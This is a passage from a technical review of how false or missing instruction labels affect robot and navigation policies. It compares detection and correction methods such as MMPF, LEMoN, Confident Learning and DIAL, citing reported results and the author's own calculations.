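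The theorem also assumes that the teacher is perfectly consistent, so its descriptions follow the same distribution as people's requests. In the fourth row, this means people only ask for "the drawer". If they ask for "the left drawer" while the teacher leaves out the side, the consistency assumption fails as well.

A longer task can be treated as a single choice among whole trajectories, as long as the agent makes all its decisions from the starting state. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions, so it can handle very many trajectories. But it also becomes useless when descriptions leave out a detail that nobody cares about. If the robot can open the left drawer with two slightly different grips, and the teacher describes them in the same way, the two columns are identical and $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero.

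The theorem assumes consistency, so it doesn't cover false descriptions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ doesn't reveal them. A teacher who always swaps left and right has a $\sigma_{\min}$ of 1, the same as a perfect teacher, because the teacher's descriptions still distinguish the two drawers.

The proof can nevertheless be adapted to show what such an agent converges to. The adaptation, which is the author's own, replaces $P^*(a \mid s)$ with the action frequencies that would make this teacher's descriptions match people's requests. If 80% of requests are for the left drawer, this means opening the right drawer 80% of the time. The agent converges to these frequencies as fast as it would converge to the correct ones with a perfect teacher, and then opens the wrong drawer on every request.

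### A guarantee that measures agreement with the teacher

Misra and colleagues study the same kind of training over a limited number of rounds. In round $t$, the agent receives a context $s_t$ and an instruction $x_t$, produces a response $y_t$ (for a robot, a trajectory), and gets a description $x'_t$ from the teacher. They score the response by the probability that the teacher would have described it with the original instruction, $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$. The agent never sees this score. Its regret over $T$ rounds is how far its total score falls below the best possible one:

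$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t) \right)$$

Learning can be very slow if nothing connects one response to another. With $K$ possible responses and a large enough number of rounds $T$, every algorithm has some problem where its regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/8$ with a fixed positive probability. The proof uses a teacher that picks between two instructions almost at random for every response. One response gets the first instruction slightly more often than the others do, and the agent has to find it by trial and error. For a robot, $K$ is enormous because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

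Their algorithm, LORIL, avoids this by assuming that the teacher's probabilities have a simple structure:

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f^*(x)^\top g^*(y, s)$$

Here $g^*$ turns a response and its context into a list of $d$ numbers, $f^*$ does the same for an instruction, and the product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The agent is given $g^*$ and has to learn $f^*$. In each round, LORIL estimates $f^*$ from the descriptions so far, then picks the response with the highest estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty. Its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor that depends on $d$ and on how many candidates for $f^*$ there are, but not on the number of responses. LORIL's regret was 12.3% lower than the next best method's on a synthetic task and 4.8% lower on a task of choosing an image that matches an instruction.

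The guarantee holds for any fixed teacher with this structure, including one whose descriptions are wrong. In Case A, opening the left drawer when asked to scores 0.7, and nothing else scores higher, so an agent that does it has no regret. In Case B, opening the right drawer in response to "open the left drawer" scores 1, because this teacher would call it opening the left drawer, so an agent could have zero regret and still fail every drawer request.

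The assumed structure doesn't exclude Case B either. Errors that depend only on the true description change $f^*$ but not $g^*$ or the number of dimensions. The guarantee still applies as long as the algorithm's candidates include the changed $f^*$.

When the teacher's descriptions omit details, the regret that the guarantee limits gets smaller. Suppose the teacher writes "open the drawer" nine times out of ten and names the correct drawer otherwise. The correct response to "open the left drawer" then scores only 0.1, so an agent that opens the wrong drawer every time has a regret of only 0.1 per round. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that the agent follows instructions, unless the teacher's descriptions are true and specific.

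### Trajectories that the agent produced itself

The mixture formula assumes that errors depend only on the true description and the state. A teacher who sees the original request may violate this assumption by repeating the request as the description, even when the agent did something else. The description is then false, but small-loss selection can still favour it because the agent produced the trajectory in response to that request. The following analysis is the author's own.

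Suppose the agent samples its trajectories from $\pi(e \mid s, x)$, where $x$ is the request. If the teacher gives all of them the same description $d$, their average loss is

$$\mathbb E_{e \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, x)}\bigl[-\log \pi(e \mid s, d)\bigr] = \text{entropy of } \pi(\cdot \mid s, x) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s, d)\bigr)$$

The KL term can't be negative, and it is zero when $d = x$. So no other fixed description has a lower loss than the request, averaged over all the trajectories. This doesn't make the repeated request better than an accurate description, which changes with the trajectory.

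For example, suppose a partly trained agent opens the correct drawer 60% of the time, whichever drawer it is asked to open. On its trajectories for "open the left drawer", the average loss at the choice of drawer is 0.67 if the teacher always repeats the request, 0.75 if the teacher always writes "open the right drawer", and 0.51 if the teacher describes each trajectory correctly.

On failed trajectories alone, the repeated request has a lower loss than the true description only if the failure is more probable given the request than given the true description. The table gives the losses for single failures at different stages of training. In the first four rows, the agent opened the right drawer when asked for the left one. In the last row, it knocked over a jug when asked for a cup.

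| Policy | Probability of this failure given the request | Probability given the true description | Loss of the repeated request | Loss of the true description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Has partly learned them | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Has learned them well | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Has exchanged left and right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
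| Has never seen "knock over the jug" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 3.00 |

The bias therefore disappears on failures once the agent understands both phrases, and small-loss selection would then catch the repetitions. The bias persists if the agent has learned the wrong meanings or the true description is new to it. The jug example matters most for hindsight relabelling, because the agent could learn the most from a new description of an accidental behaviour. Subtracting the agent's loss when it is given no description still leaves the false description with the lower score. If the agent knocks over the jug in 5% of all trajectories, the subtraction gives −1.39 for the false description and 0 for the true one.

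Filtering can also make it harder for an agent to recover from wrong meanings. Suppose people ask for the left and right drawers equally often, and the agent opens the wrong one 95% of the time. On half of these failures the teacher gives the original request as the description, and otherwise the teacher correctly describes what the agent did. Among the new pairs labelled "open the left drawer", 47.5% then show the agent opening the right-hand drawer. Training on all the new pairs, unfiltered, would halve the agent's failure rate from 95% to 47.5%, and each further round with new trajectories would halve it again.

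The current policy, however, gives the false pairs a loss of 0.05 and the true pairs a loss of 3.0. If small-loss selection drops 47.5% of the pairs, the exact share of errors, it drops only true pairs, and the failure rate after training is still 90.5%. Han and colleagues got their best results by dropping 1.25 times as many pairs as there are errors. Doing that here would remove every true pair and raise the failure rate to 100%, and further rounds of filtering would never lower it.

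Hiding the request from the teacher would prevent this kind of error. The ILIAD protocol does this in principle, because its teacher's description depends only on the trajectory. If the teacher needs the request for context, one could instead compute the losses with a policy trained on other data, provided that policy has learned the correct meanings.

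## Experiments that inject wrong instructions into robot data

When researchers corrupt instructions on purpose, they know which ones are wrong, so they can count how many a filter finds and measure whether the policy improves. Holk and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in robotics, but they used human demonstrations labelled with instructions rather than an agent's own attempts described in hindsight. Only Cideron and colleagues, who swapped attributes, and Xu and colleagues, who shuffled instructions, seem to have injected errors into hindsight data so far, and neither experiment compared filters.

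A false instruction should damage a policy in much the same way whether it is attached to a human demonstration or to an agent's own attempt, because the training loss is the same. Methods for detecting false instructions may work less well on the agent's data. A vote among neighbours needs many similar examples of each task, which human demonstrations provide. An agent's early attempts are clumsy and varied, and some fit no task on the list. The agent may also perform one behaviour hundreds of times and another only twice.

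*PerturBot* (2026) comes closer to hindsight relabelling. It cuts extra robot recordings, including failed attempts, into segments and labels each one with a correct instruction for what the robot did there, never with the failed attempt's original goal. It also keeps each chunk of training actions within a single segment, because a chunk that crossed into the next segment would teach the policy the start of the next behaviour under the wrong instruction. An audit of whole trajectories could easily miss this error.

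### How MMPF combines its evidence

The neighbour vote is only one part of MMPF, the audit by Holk and colleagues. The full procedure is:

1. Encode the trajectory separately for each source, meaning each camera and the robot's joint readings. A pretrained video model encodes the cameras. A small network, trained on the same data without the instructions, encodes the joint readings.
2. Within each source $m$, take the weighted vote of the 30 nearest neighbours.
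3. Compare the trajectory's embedding $z_{i,m}$ with each task's prototype $\mu_{y,m}$, the average embedding of all trajectories labelled with task $y$, and convert the distances to probabilities:

$$p^{\text{proto}}_m(y \mid i) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_{i,m} - \mu_{y,m} \rVert}{\tau_m}\right)$$

4. Multiply each task's share of the vote by its prototype probability, take the square root, and rescale. A task needs support from both to score well.
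5. Give each source a reliability between 0 and 1, where $H$ is the entropy of its probabilities and $C$ is the number of tasks:

$$r_{i,m} = 1 - \frac{H(p_m(\cdot \mid i))}{\log C}$$

6. Multiply the sources together, using the reliabilities as exponents:

$$p(y \mid i) \propto \prod_m p_m(y \mid i)^{\,r_{i,m}}$$

7. Flag the pair if the most probable task differs from the label, and propose that task as the correction.

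Suppose the robot in the running example opens the left drawer while something blocks most of the head camera's view. The head camera's evidence is spread over all ten tasks, with slightly more for opening the right drawer. The joint readings show that the robot opened a drawer but not which one.

| Source | Left drawer | Right drawer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head camera | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
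| Wrist camera | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Joint readings | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Combined | 0.90 | 0.10 | |

The head camera's two-to-one preference for the wrong drawer has almost no effect, because its reliability is close to zero.

However, entropy measures how confident a source is, not whether it is right. In Case B, where the vote is unanimous but wrong, entropy is close to zero and reliability is close to 1, so the weighting gives this kind of mistake the most influence.

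The neighbour vote contributed most of the method's performance when Holk and colleagues removed parts of the method on one of the real-robot datasets. The full method had an F1 score of 91.8. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that are bad, with recall, the share of bad pairs that are flagged.) The neighbour vote without prototypes scored 89.5, and the full method without reliability weights scored 89.4. Using prototypes alone flagged every bad episode, but only a third of the flagged episodes were bad, which is roughly what flagging everything would achieve.

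### The methods it competed against

Holk and colleagues compared MMPF with LEMoN, Confident Learning, and a retrieval method adapted from DIAL, an instruction-labelling system. Confident Learning looks for labels that a classifier confidently contradicts, and the retrieval method scores how similar the instruction's embedding is to the video's.

Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, designed their method for image captions, so it doesn't need a list of labels. It gives each pair of an input $x$ and a text $y$ a suspicion score:

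$$s = d(x, y) + \beta\, s_n + \gamma\, s_m$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between the input and its own text in a shared embedding space. The term $s_n$ is the average distance from this text to the texts of similar inputs, and $s_m$ is the average distance from this input to the inputs of similar texts. Both averages give less weight to neighbours that are far away or look mislabelled. On three of four captioning datasets, LEMoN beat every other method that needed no training, by up to 6.3 points of AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one.

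The theory behind LEMoN assumes that the same share $p$ of every example's neighbours is mislabelled. The average gap in scores between right and wrong pairs is then proportional to $1-p$, so it shrinks as errors become more common but stays positive for any $p$ below 1. Errors concentrated in one kind of situation break this assumption, because $p$ is high in that situation and low elsewhere. The theory also assumes that a false text's neighbours come with dissimilar inputs. In Case B their inputs are very similar, because the teacher made the same mistake on all of them, so a false pair looks correct.

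### The injected errors

The simulated data came from LIBERO, a widely used collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Three of its four suites vary the objects (LIBERO-Object), their positions (LIBERO-Spatial) or the goal (LIBERO-Goal), and the fourth combines longer tasks (LIBERO-10). Holk and colleagues made 30% of the instructions wrong, using either confusable errors or errors concentrated in one of five clusters per task. In the real-robot data, they also made 30% of the instructions wrong, but the errors were random.

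It is unclear how the clustered errors add up to 30%. Five equal clusters hold 20% of a task's demonstrations each, so changing every label in one of them gives an error rate of only 20%. Perhaps the chosen clusters were larger than average and nearly all their labels were wrong. Or perhaps 30% was the error rate inside the chosen cluster, which would make the overall rate about 6%. The error rate inside the cluster determines whether the correct label can still win a vote, and it would be near 100% in the first case and 30% in the second.

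LIBERO is so small that even completely wrong clusters may be easy to find. It has 50 demonstrations per task, so an average cluster has ten. If all ten have the same wrong label, at most nine of the 30 neighbours that vote on each trajectory come from its own cluster, and the other 21 can be correctly labelled demonstrations of the same task. With 5,000 demonstrations per task, the average cluster would have 1,000, and all 30 neighbours could have the same wrong label.

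### How many errors the audits found

The table gives F1 scores. With 30% errors, flagging every pair would score 46.

| Suite | Errors | MMPF | Confident Learning | Retrieval | LEMoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | Confusable | 88.9 | 82.1 | 89.0 | 74.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | Clustered | 99.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 | 63.5 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Confusable | 99.6 | 64.8 | 79.9 | 60.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Clustered | 95.5 | 62.7 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
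| LIBERO-Object | Confusable | 100.0 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 88.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | Clustered | 98.6 | 69.7 | 97.4 | 72.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Confusable | 91.9 | 52.2 | 71.6 | 53.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Clustered | 90.2 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 55.7 |

Clustered errors weren't consistently harder to find than confusable ones. On LIBERO-Object, Confident Learning fell from 93.0 with confusable errors to 69.7 with clustered ones, perhaps because its classifier learned the cluster's wrong labels as if they were a rule. If so, its score should also have fallen on LIBERO-10, but it rose from 82.1 to 94.0. The type of error may matter less than how compact the clusters are and how distinct the tasks are.

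Some of MMPF's lead comes from where each method sets its cutoff between right and wrong pairs. On LIBERO-10 with clustered errors, LEMoN ranked the pairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.6, but its F1 was only 63.5. Holk and colleagues write that they set the cutoffs of the score-based baselines at the known error rate, which nobody would know for a real dataset. But if LEMoN's cutoff had flagged exactly as many pairs as there were errors, an F1 of 63.5 would have limited its area under the precision-recall curve to about 89. That area was 97.8, so the cutoff must have been in the wrong place. On LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, MMPF did rank the pairs better, with an AUROC of at least 99.0 on both, while no other method exceeded 83.1.

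Holk and colleagues built both kinds of simulated error using the same video embeddings that all the detectors search. A real teacher's mistakes may not follow the structure of those embeddings. If a captioning model mixes up two behaviours that the video encoder also fails to separate, the detectors can't find the mistake. In simulation, MMPF proposed the right task for 100% of the wrong pairs it found, but Holk and colleagues acknowledge that the well-separated tasks and the way they injected errors helped. In the real-robot data, where the injected errors don't depend on the embeddings, MMPF proposed the right task for 97.9% of the wrong pairs it found on one dataset and 94.9% on the other. However, those errors were uniformly random, which is the easiest kind to correct.

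### What filtering did for the policies

Holk and colleagues then dropped the flagged demonstrations and trained SmolVLA three times per condition. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The table gives average success rates. In its last column, the instruction conflicts with what the scene suggests.

| Filter | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Object, conflict |
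|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 86.2% | 15.0% |
| Confident Learning | 52.3% | 62.8% | 66.2% | 85.8% | 30.8% |
| Retrieval | 50.5% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 85.0% | 29.5% |
| LEMoN | 17.0% | 45.3% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 24.5% |
| MMPF | 51.2% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.2% | 30.9% |

On the ordinary tests, MMPF helps most clearly on LIBERO-Goal, where the 95% interval is 50.6% to 66.7% without filtering and 71.8% to 83.2% with it. On LIBERO-Spatial, the intervals overlap a lot.

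Filtering with LEMoN seriously hurt policy performance on LIBERO-10, possibly because its cutoff flagged too many pairs. With clustered errors, LEMoN ranked pairs almost perfectly but had an F1 of 63.5, which could mean that it flagged more than twice as many pairs as there were errors. At a 30% error rate, that would discard nearly two thirds of the demonstrations. This explanation is only a guess, because Holk and colleagues don't state which type of error they used in the policy experiments.

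The experiment also lacks comparisons that would help interpret it. None of the filters used the policy's own loss, so there is no result for small-loss selection or co-teaching. The experiment didn't train a policy on entirely correct labels, so we don't know how much of the damage MMPF repaired on LIBERO-Goal. It also had no condition that dropped the same number of demonstrations at random.

### When the scene gives the task away

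On LIBERO-Object, making 30% of the instructions wrong seemed to do no harm. Each scene contains clues about which task its demonstrations show, so the policy can learn to pick up the soup in the soup scene and ignore the instruction. In the mixture formula for what a policy learns from noisy pairs, $P(d \mid s)$ is then 1 for one task and 0 for the rest, so description errors can't change the result. The errors may even make the policy more likely to ignore language, because the scene predicts the right task every time and the instruction is right only 70% of the time.

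The ordinary success score did not reveal the damage, which appeared when Holk and colleagues kept the scenes but changed the instructions, for example by asking for milk in the soup scene. Success was then 15.0% without filtering and about 31% after filtering with Confident Learning or MMPF. Without filtering, the robot grasped the requested object in 28.3% of trials and the scene's original target in 40.3%. With MMPF, these figures were 41.4% and 14.3%.

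This test is similar to one in *When Vision Overrides Language*, where Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied policies trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, with no injected errors. They first removed the instruction. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 98.2% of the time on LIBERO-Object, but only 10.0% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. This would explain why cleaning the instructions raised ordinary success on LIBERO-Goal but not on LIBERO-Object.

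Fang and colleagues then gave policies new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. On average, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction 0.4% of the time and carried out the task it had trained on in that scene 78.6% of the time. For $\pi_{0.5}$, a stronger policy, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. So correct labels don't guarantee that a policy follows instructions, and filtering can only fix the failures that false labels cause.

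Other experiments also suggest that policies can ignore what an instruction says. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", the policy $\pi_0$ still succeeded 43.4% of the time on LIBERO-Object, but only 2.2% on LIBERO-Goal. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a policy told to pick up tomato sauce picked up the butter it had trained on. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that replacing nouns had a limited effect on two policies in every LIBERO suite except LIBERO-Goal. But random sentences lowered success for all four policies it tested, so the policies react to wording that looks nothing like an instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares this to the Stroop effect, where people are slow to name the colour of ink because they are more practised at reading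 the word.

Small-loss selection needs a policy that uses the instructions, and would therefore find almost none of the wrong ones on LIBERO-Object. MMPF doesn't use the policy, and its F1 score there was close to 100. Where the scene reveals the task, an audit that doesn't depend on the policy is a better choice.

Fang and colleagues also tested something that bears on the idea of subtracting the loss of a policy that sees no description. They compute the actions with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference when the robot acts:

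$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}), \qquad \omega > 1$$

This raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s average success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained policy produced the second set of actions. Training a single network for both roles, by blanking some of the instructions at random, reduced the share of trials in the spatial suite in which the robot touched the right object from 39.3% to 9.5%. Keeping falsely described trajectories with a blank description could have the same effect, at least in scenes that reveal the task, so training two networks is probably safer.

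More varied data also helped. On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ was given 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and none of putting the cup in a basket, and it failed the basket task in all ten attempts. With two demonstrations of the basket task, it succeeded in eight of ten. An agent's own failures might supply this variety without extra demonstrations, since a robot that misses its goal often does something else in the same scene. If so, hindsight data would be less prone to the problem than LIBERO, but nobody seems to have measured this.

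### Dropping or correcting the flagged pairs

The real-robot experiments by Holk and colleagues are the best available comparison between dropping flagged pairs and correcting them. Their "Table" dataset has 1,260 demonstrations of focusing on, moving to, picking up and placing a mug or a sheet of paper. Each result below comes from 80 attempts.

| Flagged demonstrations | Audit | Success | 95% interval |
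|---|---|---|---|
| All kept unchanged | None | 73.8% | 63.2–82.1% |
| Dropped | Confident Learning | 67.5% | 56.6–76.8% |
| Dropped | MMPF | 78.8% | 68.6–86.3% |
| Corrected | Confident Learning | 85.0% | 75.6–91.2% |
| Corrected | MMPF | 90.0% | 81.5–94.8% |

Dropping performed too similarly to no cleaning to say whether it helped. Correction with MMPF looks like a real improvement over no cleaning. Their intervals just overlap, but a gap as large as 72 successes against 59 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that correction beats dropping is weaker, since with MMPF correction had 72 successes and dropping had 63. The intervals cover only chance variation between attempts, and a second training run might have given a different policy.

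For placing, correction did much better than dropping with MMPF, as reported earlier, but dropping did better with Confident Learning (60% against 40%). Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so neither placing result is reliable. For picking up, correction did better than dropping with both audits (95% against 75% with MMPF, and 100% against 45% with Confident Learning).

An experiment on a second dataset, with 2,980 demonstrations of moving a bottle or a mug, tested only correction. Success rates over 40 attempts each were 62.5% without cleaning, 60.0% with Confident Learning and 77.5% with MMPF, and all three intervals overlap.

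Confident Learning's correction may have failed on this second dataset because it flagged too many pairs. It ranked pairs very well on both datasets, with an AUROC of 98.5 on Table and 99.6 on the bottle and mug data, but its F1 scores were only 78.3 and 66.8. If it flagged nearly all the errors along with many correct pairs, about 64% of the flagged pairs were actually false on Table and between 50% and 58% on the bottle and mug data. By the earlier rule, correction then reduces the number of errors only if the proposed instruction is right for at least 56% of the false pairs on Table and at least 73% on the bottle and mug data. Confident Learning's proposed instructions were right for 85.6% and 67.2%. Correction would therefore have reduced the number of errors on Table and increased it on the bottle and mug data, which fits the policy results.

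### Random and constant errors elsewhere in robot data

None of these experiments included an error as consistent as Case B. The nearest comparison in robot learning is *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), which added noise to the actions, not the instructions, in demonstrations of a simulated picking task. Ordinary imitation succeeded 74.8% of the time with uniform noise centred on zero, but 0% of the time when that noise had a constant offset of 0.4. With Gaussian noise, the offset reduced success from 44.4% to 8.8%.

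Averaging over many demonstrations removes errors that point in different directions but keeps an offset they all share. Similarly, a vote can correct scattered wrong labels but not labels that are consistently swapped. When the demonstrations had an offset, a diffusion model trained to restore them brought success back to 35.8% for uniform noise and 76.4% for Gaussian noise. This result doesn't justify expecting a similar recovery for descriptions, because a constant shift in movement can leave physical traces, whereas swapped words can be consistent with the data.

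*PAVE* (2026) is closer to hindsight training in one respect, because its labels describe the robot's own attempts. However, the labels aren't in words, and they come from a critic, a network that judges how well an attempt is going. Randomly flipping 10% of these labels lowered success on one benchmark from 87.0% to 83.8%, and flipping 20% lowered it to 82.7%. The policy also had demonstrations, which this experiment left intact. *PAVE* warns that systematic errors on rare recovery behaviour are a different risk, and that its results don't guarantee robustness to them.

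### Wrong instructions in navigation

Researchers in vision-and-language navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building, have studied more realistic mistakes. In *Mind the Error! Detection and Localization of Instruction Errors in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Taioli, Rosa and colleagues (2024) changed individual words to imitate human confusion. They replaced directions with their opposites, rooms with rooms that are often next door, and objects with others found in the same kind of room. The policy had trained on the usual instructions, so it encountered these errors only at test time.

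The table shows the drop in success from each change and the AUROC of two detectors that compared the instruction with what the agent saw. One detector was a network trained on injected errors. The other used CLIP, a pretrained image-text model, to check whether the agent had passed the rooms and objects mentioned in the instruction.

| Wrong words | Fall in success | Trained detector | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
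| One direction | 18.6% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| One object | 8.5% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| One room | 6.7% | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| A room and an object | 11.5% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| All three | 30.6% | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Direction errors did the most damage of any single change and were almost impossible to detect. This is discouraging for hindsight relabelling, since a teacher could easily swap left and right. However, these errors may be easier to detect in hindsight descriptions than in this experiment, where the agent had followed the wrong instruction before the detector saw the path. If the agent was wrongly told to turn left and did so, its turn matches the instruction, and only a missing landmark further on can reveal the mistake. A hindsight description is written after the trajectory, so a false "left" contradicts the trajectory directly.

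Taioli and colleagues also ran the trained detector on existing validation sets to look for mistakes nobody had injected. In one set, it flagged 25 of 1,839 episodes, and eight of those had wrong or ambiguous instructions. In another, with a different policy and much longer instructions, it flagged 118 of 3,669, and ten of those had a problem. A detector that scores well on injected errors can therefore still raise many false alarms on real data, where errors are much rarer.

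Dropping everything the detector flagged would have wasted data in both datasets. The agent can instead ask the user about the suspicious words, as in *I2EDL* (2024). A teacher could answer the same kind of question about a description, although a teacher model that always confuses left and right would presumably repeat the mistake.

Large multimodal models also have trouble detecting descriptions that give the correct steps in the wrong order. *NavBench* (2025) tested whether such models can match instructions to routes. Most of them rejected unrelated instructions, and their results varied on wrong directions and objects, but all of them did badly on reordered steps. A model used to check descriptions of long trajectories might therefore accept "put the cup in the drawer, then open it" when the robot opened the drawer first.

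Much of the other work on faulty navigation instructions offers little evidence about false descriptions. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) mostly change the tone of instructions, capitalise words, hide unimportant ones or add misleading prompts, leaving the original directions intact. *VLN-NF* (2026) sends agents to look for objects that aren't there, so the right response is to search and report failure.

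These experiments all introduce errors at test time, whereas a hindsight teacher's mistakes enter during training. *ETP-R1* (2025) provides some evidence about errors in training, although they weren't injected deliberately. It pretrained a navigation policy with synthetic instructions from two sources, one of which often described things that weren't there. Adding only that source to the human data gave significantly worse next-action predictions than adding only the better one. Yet using both raised final performance by 6.55% over the better source alone, so the faulty instructions still helped when there were enough good ones alongside them.

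## Errors that human annotators and captioning models make

Results from experiments with injected errors apply to real training only if human annotators and captioning models make similar mistakes. Few projects have measured how often their annotators or captioning models are wrong, and fewer have sorted the mistakes by kind. The available evidence points mostly to confusable and systematic errors.

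### A teacher that learns from the agent's successes

HIGhER, a method by Cideron and colleagues, trains an instruction generator on the agent's successes and uses it to relabel the failures. The agent still learns from rewards as well. It moves through a simulated room with ten objects and gets requests such as "fetch a tiny light blue ball". Each success gives the generator one correct training pair, consisting of the final image and the request.

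In a separate test, the generator described about 20% of final images correctly after training on 1,000 pairs and 70% after 5,000. When the agent had to collect the successes itself, accuracy reached 78% after five million steps. When Cideron and colleagues switched the generator on after 1,000 successes, at about 18% accuracy, the agent's success rate started to rise immediately. It ended up close to that of an agent with perfect descriptions, while an agent without relabelling succeeded only about 10% of the time. Switching the generator on at the start, or waiting until it was about 50% accurate, made no difference to the final result. So in this environment there was no minimum accuracy below which relabelling did harm.

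One reason is that a wrong description is usually partly right. If 20% of descriptions are entirely correct and errors in the four attributes are independent, about 67% of the attributes are correct. In the swapping experiment, only 6% of descriptions were entirely correct when half of all attributes were swapped, but the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. On average, 1.7 attributes are enough to pick out an object in the room, so an agent can learn a lot from a description with two correct attributes.

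The rewards also limit the damage. Excluding episodes that ran out of time, relabelled attempts fell from about 40% of the stored data when the generator started to 15% by the end, while successes rose from 10% to 60%. The agent therefore depended less on its teacher over time. ADEL, which has no rewards, would continue to depend on its teacher.

Cideron and colleagues don't break down the generator's errors by attribute. A small network probably confuses the same two shades repeatedly, but the experiment swapped attributes at random, so tolerance for real errors may be lower than the swapping results suggest.

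### More descriptions or more accurate ones

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, measured both the accuracy of their teacher and the success of the resulting policies. Their method, DIAL, starts from 80,000 demonstrations that human operators recorded with a real kitchen robot, following 551 fixed commands. The descriptions come after the fact, but the behaviour is not an agent's own, and the operators had already discarded failed attempts. DIAL adds new descriptions as follows:

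1. Annotators look at the first and last frame of 2,800 demonstrations and write how one would tell a robot to get from one to the other. Each demonstration gets two descriptions.
2. These 5,600 pairs fine-tune CLIP, the pretrained image-text model, to match descriptions with pairs of frames.
3. CLIP scores 18,719 candidate descriptions against every demonstration. About half the candidates come from the annotators and half from the language model GPT-3.
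4. A selection rule decides which candidates to keep, and a policy trains on the original data plus the new pairs.

Xiao and colleagues compared two selection rules. Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ best candidates for every demonstration, however poor they are. Min-$p$ converts the scores to probabilities and keeps only candidates above a threshold:

$$P(l \mid s_0, s_T) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(l, s_0, s_T)/\alpha)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\text{sim}(l', s_0, s_T)/\alpha)} \ \ge\ p$$

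Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between description $l$ and the first and last frames $s_0$ and $s_T$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A demonstration with no convincing candidate gets no new description.

Human raters judged the accuracy of the new descriptions on a sample of 50 demonstrations. The success figures in the table are for instructions that did not appear in training. The fourth column is the author's own calculation, which assumes that all the original labels are correct and that training draws on all pairs equally.

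| Selection rule | New pairs | New descriptions that are true | Error rate in all training data | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new descriptions | 0 | – | 0% | 42.5% |
| Min-$p$, 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 4% | 56.3% |
| Min-$p$, 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 10% | 60.0% |
| Top-1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 15% | 50.0% |
| Min-$p$, 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 23% | 40.0% |
| Top-3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 26% | 48.8% |
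| Top-10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 39% | 35.0% |

Adding descriptions helped even though nearly a third were false, because the policy learned words from them that the fixed commands lacked. Success on instructions involving positions such as "left" and "right" rose from 46% to 68% with the 0.2 threshold. With ten descriptions per demonstration, the false ones cancelled the benefit.

Success falls fairly steadily as the error rate in the whole dataset rises, and tracks the error rate among the new pairs alone less closely. Top-1 and the 0.2 threshold are almost equally accurate on the new pairs, but top-1 adds twice as many false descriptions. The fall in success from 60% to 35% is too large to put down to chance. But because each policy had only about 80 attempts, the ten-point gap between top-1 and the 0.2 threshold could easily be chance, as could the gap between the two strictest thresholds.

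A stricter threshold relabels fewer demonstrations. At 0.3, at least 79% of the demonstrations get no new description, yet 24% of the accepted descriptions are still false. CLIP gives these false descriptions high probabilities, so raising the threshold further would reject many other descriptions in order to remove them. Min-$p$ is also more likely to reject descriptions of behaviour that people describe in many ways. If six candidates are equally good paraphrases of one another, each has a probability of at most 0.17, so a threshold of 0.2 rejects all six. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases before applying the threshold would avoid this.

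Most of DIAL's wrong labels must be easy to confuse with the correct ones, because CLIP picks sentences that suit a similar pair of frames. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately introduced false details by prompting GPT-3 to embellish commands, so that "pick up the orange" might become "retrieve the orange from the sink". They relied on CLIP to reject whatever didn't fit the scene. About 14% of the instructions CLIP chose came from GPT-3.

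Describing behaviour from only the first and last frames can also cause systematic errors. If the robot lifts a can and sets it down further left, the two frames look the same as if it had pushed the can there. A teacher that writes "push" for such frames will be wrong every time the robot lifts. Checkers need to see the whole video, because the annotators saw the same two frames and using their descriptions as a trusted set wouldn't reveal the mistake.

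### What models get wrong in robot video

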